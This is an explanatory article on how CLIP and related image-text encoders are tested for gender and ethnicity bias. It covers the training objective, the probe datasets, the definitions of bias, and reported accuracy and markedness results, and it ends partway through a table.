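# Measuring gender and ethnicity bias in CLIP and similar image-text encoders

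## How CLIP compares pictures with words, and what bias means in such a model

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. A photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" receive similar lists. Software can use these lists to sort pictures under written labels, search a photo collection with a typed phrase, or provide input to a larger AI system. Models of this kind are called contrastive encoders, after their training method.

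Many of the pictures that contrastive encoders process show people. Since 2021, a growing number of studies have measured whether the output depends on the gender or race of the person shown, and it often does. The implications are less clear because researchers use "bias" to mean several different things, and an encoder can have one kind of bias without another.

### Two encoders, one space

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP in several sizes. The image network is either a ResNet, an older design, or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches. The names of the Vision Transformer versions appear throughout the bias literature. ViT-B/32 is a base-sized network with patches 32 pixels wide, and ViT-L/14 is a large one with patches 14 pixels wide. The text network is also a Transformer.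 Each network outputs a vector, called an embedding, which CLIP rescales to length one. The score for a picture and a text is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The OpenAI team trained CLIP on 400 million pictures with their accompanying text, collected from public sources on the internet. They searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries, mostly common words and article titles from English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. They used this text in place of hand-written labels, so the training data includes whatever habits web users have when they describe people.

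The team first tried to make the model predict each caption word for word, which proved slow. They switched to an easier task: given a batch of pictures and captions, work out which caption belongs to which picture. With 32,768 pairs in a batch there are over a billion possible pairings, and only 32,768 of them are real. Training pushes the similarity of the real pairs up and that of the rest down. For a batch of *N* pairs, the quantity that training minimises is

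$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\tau s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{\tau s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\tau s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{\tau s_{ji}}}\right]$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of picture *i* and caption *j*, and $\tau$ is a scale factor that training adjusts along with everything else. The left-hand term is small when each picture matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch. The right-hand term is small when each caption matches its own picture best. Nothing in the formula restricts which features of a picture may help. If captions containing "nurse" come mostly with pictures of women, then looking like a woman is useful evidence for "nurse", and training will reward an encoder for using it.

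### From a similarity to a label

Zero-shot classification reuses the same machinery. The user writes a set of labels, usually inside a template such as "a photo of a doctor", and CLIP computes the similarity $s_k$ between the picture and each label *k*. A softmax then converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{100\,s_k}}{\sum_{j}e^{100\,s_j}}$$

The 100 is the scale factor $\tau$. Radford and colleagues capped $\tau$ at 100 because larger values made training unstable, and the released models use about that value.

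Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.26 with "a photo of a doctor", 0.24 with "a photo of a nurse" and 0.21 with "a photo of a teacher". Multiplying these by 100 gives 26, 24 and 21. Relative to the largest, their exponentials are 1, 0.135 and 0.007, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. These probabilities make the model look confident in "doctor", even though the three similarities are close.

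So a small systematic difference between groups can have a large effect. A shift of 0.01 in one similarity score multiplies the odds between two labels by about 2.7. If the doctor in the photograph were a woman, and her picture scored 0.27 with "nurse" while the other two scores stayed the same, the model would assign "nurse" a probability of 73%.

The probabilities also depend on which labels the user supplies. Removing "doctor" from the original list raises "nurse" from 12% to 95%, even though the picture and the encoder are the same. In *Evaluating CLIP*, OpenAI's follow-up study, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) saw a related effect when they used CLIP ViT-L/14 to name celebrities in photographs. It chose the right name 59.2% of the time from a list of 100, and 43.3% from a list of 1,000. They also warn that any developer can define a class, and that the choice of classes can change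 how biases appear. The wording around the label matters too. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, the template "A photo of a {label}." improved accuracy by 1.3% over the label alone. A bias score from zero-shot classification therefore measures the encoder together with the label set and template.

Image search reverses the procedure by keeping the text fixed and ranking the pictures in a collection by their similarity to it. It needs no softmax because only the order of the pictures matters.

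### Which encoders current systems use

OpenAI published CLIP's weights but not its training pictures. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) explains that OpenCLIP, an open-source version, has the same architecture and training objective but was trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of web pictures with captions. Google's SigLIP changes the objective. According to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), it replaces the softmax over the batch with a separate yes-or-no judgement on each pair, which makes training more stable and less dependent on batch size. Its successor, SigLIP 2, adds training tasks that improve how the model represents individual parts of a picture.

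People usually use these encoders as parts of larger systems. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) lists conversational agents, image generators and photo editing tools among the systems that build on CLIP. Stable Diffusion, which became popular in 2022, is one such image generator. LLaVA-1.5, an early open chatbot that accepts pictures, connects OpenAI's ViT-L/14 to a language model (*Counting Circuits*, 2026).

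Newer systems have largely moved to the SigLIP family. Most multimodal language models (those that take in pictures as well as text) still use a separately pretrained vision encoder, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, and they name SigLIP 2 as a common choice. It trained on 40 billion image-text samples, against roughly 13 billion for CLIP, which went through its 400 million pairs 32 times. Some examples:

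- Alibaba's Qwen3-VL starts from the official SigLIP 2 weights and trains them further, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).
- Google's Gemma 3 contains a SigLIP encoder of 400 million parameters that stayed frozen while the language model trained, as *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) notes.
- IBM's document-search model, which *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026) presents, also has SigLIP 2 inside.

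Exceptions are becoming more common. The Chinese lab Moonshot initialised the encoder of its 2025 model from SigLIP, according to the *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025), but for Kimi K3 it trained an encoder from scratch together with the language model. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists vision encoders of 550 million and 150 million parameters, but the 12B version has none. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) finds that this version's early and middle layers encode images instead. In controlled experiments by Brown and colleagues, an encoder trained jointly with the language model did as well as a pretrained one, which is a reason to expect more exceptions.

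Bias measurements made on OpenAI's 2021 CLIP weights still hold for those weights, but they do not measure bias in SigLIP 2. A chatbot built on SigLIP 2 generally uses only the image network and replaces the text network with a language model. A bias score that compares picture embeddings with text embeddings therefore depends partly on a text network that the chatbot does not use.

### The photographs used for testing

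To compare groups, researchers need photographs with labels for the people in them, called probe images. Many of these come from three collections. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) presents a collection of faces. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) introduces PHASE, a set of annotations for captioned web pictures. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) adds annotations of people's occupations and activities.

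| | FairFace | PHASE | FACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 108,501 faces | 18,889 pictures, 35,347 people | 32,000 pictures, 50,000 people |
| Main source | Flickr | Google Conceptual Captions | Segment Anything |
| Gender | two categories | two categories; 63.6% men, 35.1% women | perceived presentation; 67% more stereotypically male, 21% more stereotypically female |
| Race or ethnicity | White, Black, Latino, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian, Middle Eastern | the same seven plus "other"; 62.5% White | none |
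| Skin tone | none | six types | ten tones |
| Also records | age | age, emotion, activity, caption | age, hair, 52 classes of person |

FairFace is the only one of the three designed to be racially balanced. Earlier face collections consisted mostly of White people, so Kärkkäinen and Joo estimated the make-up of each country's Flickr pictures and stopped sampling from the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces. They started with the US Census Bureau's categories, counted Latino as a race, and made Middle Eastern, Indian and Southeast Asian separate categories. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few pictures of either group, so FairFace can't be used to measure how an encoder treats them.

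PHASE reflects the web more directly, including its demographic imbalance. Annotators marked 13,651 people in it as White men and only 823 as Black women, so scores for the smaller groups are noisy. Its advantage is that every picture has a caption, so researchers can check whether an encoder finds the right caption.

FACET deliberately leaves out race. Gustafson and colleagues argue that race is not a visually salient category, that labelling it makes bias worse, and that misclassification has caused people distress. They also warn against using their skin-tone labels as a substitute for race. Kärkkäinen and Joo favour labelling race, arguing that skin colour varies with the lighting and does not separate East Asian from White faces in their data. In all three datasets, the labels record what observers perceived, which may not match how the people pictured identify. Observers also agree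 less about race than about gender.

### Two senses of bias

Ramos and colleagues distinguish two definitions of bias. The first is unequal performance, where the encoder does a task with a known right answer better for one group than for another. The second is unwarranted association, where the encoder connects a group with a concept although nothing in the task justifies the connection.

Performance is the easier of the two to check. FACET's authors use recall, the share of people in a class whom the model correctly puts in that class, and subtract one group's recall from another's:

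$$\text{disparity} = \text{recall}(\text{group 1}) - \text{recall}(\text{group 2})$$

With CLIP ViT-B/32, recall was 12.9 percentage points higher for nurses and 21.7 points higher for dancers when the person looked more stereotypically female. For gardeners, it was 16.4 points higher when the person looked more stereotypically male. Garcia and colleagues ran a test less tied to occupations, checking whether CLIP ranked a picture's own caption among the five best matches. It did for 53.2% of the pictures of men and 49.8% of the pictures of women. The figures were 50.6% for people with lighter skin and 54.1% for people with darker skin, but the darker-skin group had only 318 pictures, so the gap could be chance.

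A model can make an unwarranted association even when there is no correct answer to compare its output with. Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP ViT-L/14 official photographs of members of the US Congress and a list of labels gathered from commercial image-recognition services. CLIP attached "executive" and "doctor" disproportionately often to the men. Everyone in the pictures had the same job, so differences in current occupation cannot explain the result. However, CLIP attached four occupations, including "judge", more often to the women.

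Ali and colleagues turn the two senses into formulas. Let $\hat{Y}=1$ mean that the model assigns a label, $Y=1$ that the label is correct, and let $Z$ be the person's group. For a label such as "criminal", where a photograph gives no basis for a decision, they ask for equal rates of assignment:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=\text{man}) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=\text{woman})$$

The difference between the two sides is the demographic disparity. For a label with an agreed answer, such as whether someone is wearing glasses, they compare only the people to whom it truly applies:

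$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=\text{man},\,Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=\text{woman},\,Y=1)$$

This second condition is equal recall. Which formula applies to "doctor" depends on whether the probe dataset records who is a doctor. FACET does, but FairFace does not, so Ali and colleagues expect equal rates on FairFace.

The two senses of bias can share a cause. If an encoder associates women with nursing, it will recognise female nurses more easily than male ones, producing a gap in recall. This may explain FACET's figure for nurses, though the recall figures alone cannot show whether it does.

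### A search for "a doctor"

Neither sense covers a skew already present in the world. If most of the doctors in a photo collection are men, an accurate search will return mostly men. Ali and colleagues make this objection to an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which an average of 6.4 of CLIP's top ten results for gender-neutral queries showed men. That number is hard to interpret without knowing the share of men in the collection.

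An invented example shows how the three cases differ. A collection holds 1,000 photographs, 500 of men and 500 of women, and a search for "a doctor" returns the 100 best matches.

| | Doctors in the collection | Doctors returned | Non-doctors returned | Gap in recall | Gap in share of each group returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association only | 50 men, 50 women | 40 men, 40 women | 18 men, 2 women | 0 | 3.2 points |
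| Unequal performance only | 50 men, 50 women | 45 men, 30 women | 5 men, 20 women | 30 points | 0 |
| Accurate search, skewed collection | 65 men, 35 women | 65 men, 35 women | none | 0 | 6 points |

In the top row, male and female doctors have the same 80% chance of appearing, but nearly everyone wrongly returned is a man, so being a man counts as evidence of being a doctor. In the middle row, a female doctor has a 60% chance of appearing and a male doctor 90%, even though men and women each fill half of the results. The encoder is worse at telling which women are doctors, but it doesn't return fewer women as a result, because it misses 20 women who are doctors and returns 20 who are not.

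The bottom row shows a flawless search, yet it has the largest demographic disparity, which is calculated with the equal-rates formula and shown in the final column. A disparity is evidence of an unwarranted association only if the groups do not actually differ in the attribute being tested. Face photographs with no information about occupation, or pictures of people who all have the same job, come close to meeting this condition, but an ordinary photo collection does not.

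Whether an accurate but lopsided result is acceptable depends on what the pictures are for. Ali and colleagues give the example of someone choosing photographs of scientists for recruiting material. A set that mirrors today's profession may discourage people who do not see anyone like themselves in it, so Ali and colleagues would ask for equal numbers from each group. For a decision about an individual, they would ask that group membership make no difference to the outcome. A system cannot meet both demands when the groups differ in size, so choosing a metric also means choosing between them.

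### Bias in the encoder and bias in the system

Intrinsic bias is bias measured in the pretrained encoder itself. Downstream bias is bias in the outputs of a system built on the encoder, such as a program that writes captions or answers questions about pictures. Bias transfer is the claim that bias in the encoder causes bias in the system.

Bias in an image-text encoder can plausibly carry over to the systems built on it. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* that the vision encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model. In the simplest applications, such as a photo search that ranks pictures by CLIP's similarity scores, any skew in the scores passes directly into the results users see.

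Most systems that use CLIP add other components to it. ClipCap, a captioning program, feeds CLIP's picture embeddings to a language model. When Garcia and colleagues ran it on PHASE, 7.9% of its captions gave the wrong gender for the person, compared with 4.3% for OFA, a captioning model of a different design. That is a downstream measurement, while the gap in caption matching on the same collection, 53.2% against 49.8%, is an intrinsic one. These results don't show that one caused the other. ClipCap also learned from a large set of human-written captions, and its language model had its own learned tendencies, so the gender errors could have come from CLIP, the captions or the language model.

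## How accurately CLIP recognises gender and race, and what the labels record

CLIP's accuracy on gender or race is the share of pictures for which its output matches the category chosen by the people who labelled them. The labellers usually did not know the people pictured and were judging from a photograph, so the accuracy figure depends on how they decided and how often other labellers would have made the same choice.

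### How annotators assign race and gender

Kärkkäinen and Joo hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the faces in FairFace. Three workers judged the race, gender and age group of each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, the team showed the face to three new workers and discarded it if they did not agree. The team then trained a classifier on these labels, ran it on the dataset and rechecked by hand the images where its prediction differed from the label.

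Annotators chose the FairFace labels, and nobody asked the people in the photographs how they identify. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), which uses FairFace to compare errors across groups, uses "black-annotated" instead of "Black" as a reminder of this. The labelling procedure also removed the faces annotators disagreed about most, so FairFace is probably somewhat easier to classify than a random sample of people would be.

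How much would two observers differ? Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, had two people label the same 648 pictures. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two people would produce by guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which the two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For race/ethnicity, kappa was 0.654. If the seven groups were equally common, chance agreement would be one in seven, and a kappa of 0.654 would mean they agreed on about 70% of the pictures.

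The annotators had trouble distinguishing between White, Latino and Middle Eastern people, and between East Asian and Southeast Asian people. They also disagreed over Black and Latino, and over Middle Eastern and South Asian. An automatic classifier agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other, at 0.638, so a better classifier could not have improved the match by much. Girrbach and colleagues report that other studies found lower agreement between people, and attribute the difference to their own sample, which they drew using the classifier's labels.

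Gender labels are much more consistent, at least with two categories. The classifier never labelled someone male whom the annotators had labelled female, or the reverse. They differed only over whether a picture was too unclear to judge or showed people of both genders. In some of the unclear cases, the classifier had assigned a gender based on clothing although the person was mostly hidden.

Race labels vary between datasets as well as between people. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, trained the same kind of classifier on each of four face datasets, including FairFace, using four categories that all of them share: Black, White, Asian and South Asian. Each classifier learned how its own dataset's annotators assigned those categories. The one trained on FairFace matched 85.7% of FairFace's labels and an average of 81.0% of the labels in the other three datasets. The one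 trained on BFW, another of the four, matched 90.3% of BFW's labels and an average of 72.2% in the other three.

The classifiers disagreed most about faces that FairFace labels White. Their kappa there, calculated with a version of the statistic for more than two raters, was 0.44, the lowest for any category in any of the four collections. For faces that FairFace labels Black, it was 0.67. To check whether the classifiers disagreed only because they were trained on different faces, Khan and Fu split each collection into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. In most cases, classifiers trained on the same collection agreed with one another more than the original four did, although they were trained on much less data. Khan and Fu conclude that the collections label race by conflicting rules.

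Khan and Fu also gathered 27 to 49 faces from each of eight ethnic groups. The four classifiers agreed almost perfectly about the race of Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), but poorly about Sardinians (0.49), Filipinos (0.47) and Baloch people (0.35). Agreement was 0.89 for Gambians but only 0.58 for Ethiopians. Khan and Fu read this as evidence that the categories partly encode stereotypes, and that datasets agree so well on who is Black because they include a narrow range of Black people. If they are right, an encoder's accuracy on "Black" faces may be a poor predictor of its accuracy on Ethiopian faces.

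### Objections to the categories, and reasons to keep them

FairFace's list of races mixes several kinds of group, and "Indian" is the usual example. In *Gender Bias in Multimodal Models*, Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023) object that "Indian" is a nationality, not a single race or ethnicity, and that the scheme reflects a mainly Western view. Khan and Fu point out that widening the category to all of South Asia does not help much, because it should then include people from Northeast India, some of whom an annotator would take for East Asian.

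The category "Latino" has a different problem, because it can describe ethnicity as well as race. Kärkkäinen and Joo define race by physical traits and ethnicity by cultural similarity, and they note that an Asian immigrant in Latin America can be ethnically Latino. They still treat Latino as a race that an observer can judge from the face. An annotator who may choose only one category cannot record that this immigrant is both Asian and Latino, and has no category for someone of mixed race.

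Mandal and colleagues avoided racial categories by sorting pictures by region. They searched Google Images for "man" and "woman" in local languages, with internet connections routed through nine parts of the world, and kept 70 pictures per word and region. This meant nobody had to guess a person's race, but the region label describes where the search was made, and a search from Kenya can return a photograph of someone from anywhere.

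Two-category gender labels draw similar criticism, including from researchers who use them. In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*, Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023) call their own labels reductive because the labels leave out other genders and can misgender the people shown. They would like people in a dataset to be able to state their gender and update it later.

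*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, a Sony AI dataset of 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom consented. The participants reported their own pronouns and ancestry. The team chose pronouns because people share them more readily than gender identity, and ancestry because racial categories vary between countries. The pictures cost an average of $10.75 each before legal work and quality checks, and this expense helps explain why most studies of CLIP still use FairFace.

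There are also arguments for keeping the perceived categories. Girrbach and colleagues concede that combining race with ethnicity is "inherently inconsistent", but they do it so that they can compare their results with earlier work. A second argument, which Khan and Fu attribute to other scholars, is that people are affected by the race others believe them to be. This argument suits encoders, whose only information about a person is the picture. If CLIP misclassifies a woman as a man, it will match her photograph with whatever it associates with men, however she identifies.

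These replies justify comparing an encoder's scores between perceived groups. They are weaker support for calling its answer *correct* when it matches the annotators.

### OpenAI's results on FairFace

OpenAI's 2021 paper on CLIP reports two kinds of test on FairFace. In the zero-shot test, CLIP chose among written labels that combined race and gender. In the other, the researchers used labelled examples to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes CLIP's image embeddings as input.

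Zero-shot accuracy on gender was above 95% for every racial group. *CLIP FairFace Classification*, a page of research notes, compares these figures with a re-run using ViT-L/14. OpenAI's exact wording is unknown, so the re-run used simple labels such as "a photo of a black woman".

| Accuracy on gender, zero-shot | OpenAI, 2021 | Re-run with ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 96.7% | 93.2% |
| White | 95.9% | 94.4% |
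| Indian | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| Latino | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Middle Eastern | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 96.3% | 95.3% |
| East Asian | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| All men | 96.9% | 95.2% |
| All women | 97.0% | 95.0% |

Accuracy is nearly equal for men and women in both columns. The figures for racial groups are too close together to rank the groups. White faces have the lowest accuracy in OpenAI's figures and Black faces in the re-run. Accuracy for Black faces differs by 3.5 points between the two, more than the 2.1-point gap between OpenAI's best and worst groups. Different wording may explain this difference, or a different encoder, since OpenAI did not specify which version of CLIP its figures describe.

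The results for race were far less even:

| Accuracy on race | White faces | All other faces |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 58.3% | 91.3% |
| Linear probe | 93.4% | 92.8% |

This comparison uses only two race categories, White and non-White. An East Asian face labelled "Southeast Asian" counts as correct because both groups are non-White, so the table can't show how well CLIP tells the seven groups apart.

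In a sample of 700 faces, 100 from each FairFace category, CLIP would recognise 58 of the 100 White faces at the rates in the zero-shot row. It would also label about 52 of the other 600 faces White, so nearly half of the faces it labelled White would have a different label in FairFace. Overall accuracy would still be 87%, because White faces are only a seventh of the sample.

Why does the probe do so much better with the same pictures? Both methods draw the same kind of boundary. Let $x$ be the embedding of a picture, and $t_a$ and $t_b$ the embeddings of two labels. Zero-shot classification prefers label *a* when

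$$x \cdot (t_a - t_b) > 0$$

and a linear probe chooses it when

$$x \cdot w + c > 0$$

The zero-shot rule and the probe differ only in where their direction and threshold come from. The zero-shot rule takes its direction, $t_a - t_b$, from the text network and fixes the threshold at zero, while the probe learns its direction $w$ and offset $c$ from examples.

The probe's score of 93.4% shows that CLIP's image embeddings contain the information needed to separate faces labelled White from the rest. CLIP fails when it matches those embeddings to the word "White". A badly placed threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lowering the threshold for "White" would identify more White faces, but it would normally also mislabel more of the other faces as White. The probe gains 35 points on White faces and still does slightly better on everyone else, so the direction in embedding space that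 the label words define is probably wrong too. A likely reason is that captions seldom describe a person as White.

The probe was trained on FairFace, so it learned which faces FairFace's annotators label White. Khan and Fu's four classifiers agreed least about this category. Some of the zero-shot "errors" may be faces that could reasonably be labelled either White or one of Latino and Middle Eastern, and that CLIP labels differently from the annotators.

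OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP gives accuracy of over 96% on gender for all races and about 93% on race, but does not state that these are linear-probe results. A developer who types in labels, as most CLIP users do, should expect accuracy closer to the zero-shot row, and could miss this by relying on the card. The card lists any deployed use as out of scope, and surveillance and facial recognition as always out of scope, however well the model performs.

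### Newer tests of gender recognition

Larger and newer versions of CLIP have given similar results for whole faces. Ceschini, de Oliveira Ramos and Jung (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Zero-Shot Gender Classification Using CLIP*, compared OpenCLIP models of different sizes. Models with more parameters were slightly more accurate and fairer, but more training data brought no improvement. The researchers also explored combining several wordings of the label to narrow the gap in accuracy between men and women.

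The closest evidence for SigLIP comes from a classifier that Girrbach and colleagues made by fine-tuning a SigLIP model, which means training it further on labelled examples. It scored 97.2% on gender and 87.4% on race/ethnicity. Those scores are inflated because most of the test pictures were ones on which three other AI models had already agreed. They also come from a retrained model, so they don't show how SigLIP performs with written labels alone.

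High accuracy on faces can disappear when the picture shows less of the person. In *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested three of OpenAI's CLIP models on 11,299 frontal photographs from Adience, a collection of Flickr pictures. They gave each model the full face, and then only small crops around the two eyes, because face-analysis systems sometimes have to work with faces that are covered except for the eyes. For each kind of picture, they wrote ten pairs of labels, such as "a photograph of a male eye" and "a photograph of a female eye", and averaged their embeddings.

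| Accuracy, men / women | Full face | Eye region | Eye region, threshold moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 95.1% / 93.1% | 97.7% / 49.8% | 81.6% / 77.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 97.6% / 93.7% | 98.8% / 54.9% | 82.5% / 87.6% |
| ResNet-50x16 | 94.9% / 89.7% | 99.0% / 33.9% | 75.9% / 76.7% |

All three models did well on full faces, though a little worse for women. On the eye region, they classified nearly every man as a man, but also classified about half or more of the women as men. The 99% for men in the last row does not show that the model can tell men from women, since a program that always answered "man" would score 100% for men.

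Low resolution was not the main reason the models recognised women less well from eye crops. When Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues shrank the full faces to a quarter of their size, the models still recognised women better than they did from full-resolution eye crops. The team scored each picture by subtracting its similarity to the female label from its similarity to the male one, and classified it as male if the score was above zero. Zero separated the two groups well for full faces, but for eye crops the women's scores shifted upwards, towards the male side of zero.

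Suppose the average score for eye crops is +0.015 for men and +0.005 for women. The groups differ in the expected direction, but a threshold of zero labels most of both as male, while a threshold of +0.010 would separate them much better. The final column of the table shows the results after the team chose a better threshold using other photographs from the collection. Most of the lean towards male labels disappeared, and with ViT-L/14, accuracy became higher for women than for men. Overall accuracy for that model rose from 75.6% to 85.3%. A classifier trained on the full image embeddings reached only 86.2%.

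These two failures look alike in an accuracy table but have different causes. For the eye crops, the words give a fairly good direction but the threshold is in the wrong place, whereas for White faces the direction itself seems to be wrong. This matters because a developer can fix a threshold with a modest number of labelled pictures, though they would need to do so again for each new kind of picture.

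Hair also strongly affects how CLIP labels gender. Xiang and colleagues gave CLIP the FHIBE photographs and 16 gender-related labels. It often misgendered people whose hair did not fit gender stereotypes, such as people with long hair who use he/him pronouns, and made the fewest mistakes on people whose hair fit them. Two groups can therefore have similar average accuracy even when most of the errors in each group fall on a minority of its members.

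### Recognising objects beside men and women

In all of these tests, CLIP has to name the person's gender or race. Hall and colleagues instead measured whether a model recognises ordinary objects as well when a woman is in the picture as when a man is. They tested CLIP ViT-B/32 and two systems that use CLIP to handle written labels: Detic, which draws boxes around objects, and LSeg, which assigns a label to every pixel. The pictures came from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have marked the objects by hand. The team took gender from annotations such as "mother" or "groom". The final set had 25,215 pictures and 408 kinds of object.

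Their measure was average precision. The model ranks the pictures by how well they match an object's name. At each picture that really contains the object, one computes the share of correct pictures so far, and then averages these shares. If the correct pictures stand first and third, the result is the average of 1/1 and 2/3, or 0.83. The gap for an object *c* is

$$\Delta_c = \text{AP}_c(\text{men}) - \text{AP}_c(\text{women})$$

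All three models had gaps for many objects, and an object's gap often favoured the same gender in each model. For example, the models recognised neckties better in pictures of men. The team repeated the test on COCO, another collection of annotated photographs. CLIP had 20 objects whose gap was larger than five points and favoured the same gender in both collections, and Detic had 15, so the results are not specific to one dataset.

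The causes of the gaps are less certain. The workshop version of the paper, *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups*, gives some possible reasons. Annotators had used the "necktie" label for halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck and which women wear more often, so the same label covered different objects. Hair may be more prominent in pictures of women because it tends to be longer. The measure may also contribute to the gaps. Average precision tends to be higher when an object is common, since even a random ranking will then contain more correct pictures. If men in the collection wear more neckties, a model that treats everyone alike will tend to score higher on neckties for men. The gaps are real differences in performance, but not every gap is necessarily due to bias in CLIP itself.

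### Why equal accuracy does not show equal treatment

Hall and colleagues also averaged over all the objects, and most of the difference between men and women disappeared because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. If a model scores 60 for men and 40 for women on one object, and the reverse on another, both groups average 50. Developers commonly report a single summary figure, which would not show either gap.

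A model's confidence can also differ by gender. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Hall and colleagues found that the calibration of Detic and LSeg depended on gender for many objects. They left CLIP out of this test because its similarity scores are not probabilities in that setting. If a model gives systematically lower confidence scores to neckties on women, a developer's cut-off that accepts only confident answers will drop more of those pictures.

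The high scores for recognising gender are the easiest to misread. They show that CLIP recognises men and women about equally well, but they don't measure what else it associates with each gender. Suppose an encoder is tested on images of 100 men and 100 women, none of them nurses. It could identify gender correctly for 97 people in each group, yet assign the label "nurse" to 2 of the men and 20 of the women.

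Recognising gender makes it easier for an encoder to develop this kind of skew, because an encoder with no trace of gender in its embeddings would have little basis for treating men and women differently. Consistent with this, CLIP identified men and women equally well on FairFace, yet in the photographs of members of Congress it attached "executive" more often to the men. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that calling a model "better" because it scores higher on a benchmark is inaccurate, and potentially dangerous, when those deploying it have not checked how it labels people in their own pictures.

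## Who counts as simply a person: White and male as the default

Caption writers choose which facts about a person to mention. "A person waiting for a bus", "a man waiting for a bus" and "a Black man waiting for a bus" can all accurately describe the same photograph. If writers mention race or gender more often for some groups than for others, an encoder trained on their captions may learn the same pattern.

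Linguists call this kind of asymmetry markedness. In English, the unmarked form "lion" can mean any lion, while the marked form "lioness" has an extra ending and means only a female. Later scholars applied the idea to people. A society tends to leave its dominant groups unlabelled and to name the others, so people are assumed to be heterosexual, for example, unless they are described otherwise.

### "Person" against a more specific label

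Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, turned markedness into a measurement. They ran CLIP ViT-B/32 on the 86,744 pictures in FairFace's training set and compared each one with "a photo of a person" and with seven labels that name a race, such as "a photo of a Black person". A face counted as unmarked if "person" scored higher than all seven. For a group *G* of *n* pictures, the unmarked share is

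$$U(G) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in G} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\cos(i, t_{\text{person}}) > \max_k \cos(i, t_k)\right]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, and the $t_k$ are the labels that name a race. Whether the best-scoring race label is the right one makes no difference. The researchers repeated the test with two gender labels, and again with nine age ranges.

The results for race appear below, alongside self-similarity, a second measure from the same study. Researchers had already used self-similarity to look for bias in language models.

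| FairFace category | "Person" beat every race label | Self-similarity |
|---|---|---|
| White | 47.9% | 0.573 |
| Middle Eastern | just under 17% | 0.594 |
| Latino | 5.0% or less | 0.589 |
| Black | 5.0% or less | 0.604 |
| East Asian | under 1.5% | 0.623 |
| Southeast Asian | under 1.5% | 0.623 |
| Indian | under 1.5% | 0.626 |

In the gender test, the label "person" ranked first for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. In the age test, it ranked first for about 58% of people in their thirties, 6.7% of people over 70 and fewer than 1% of children under ten. The rates can't be compared across the three tests because "person" was scored against seven other labels for race, two for gender and nine for age.

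Age and gender also interact. Among children aged three to nine, CLIP ranked "person" above the gender labels for 59.0% of boys but only 38.1% of girls. Among people in their fifties, it ranked "person" above the age labels for 47.4% of men and 25.3% of women, so it gave older women an age label more often than older men. The widest gaps were usually between White men and Black women. In the race test, CLIP ranked "person" first for at least 40% of White men in every age range and for fewer than 15% of Black women. The one exception to the general pattern was that, among people over 50, White men received a gender label more often than Black women did.

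### Does the result hold on other faces?

In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (2024), Hausladen, Knott and colleagues repeated the test with the same encoder and three sets of faces. Two of the sets, the adults in FairFace and a similar collection called UTKFace, contain real photographs. The third, CausalFace, contains artificial faces. Its makers generated a White, a Black and an Asian version of each face, male and female, and kept the clothing, background and expression as similar as they could. This time the test compared "person" with only one other label, the one for the group in question.

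| "Person" beat the group's own label | CausalFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 51.2% | 54.1% | 32.6% |
| Black | 1.0% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Asian | under 0.1% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Men | 2.9% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
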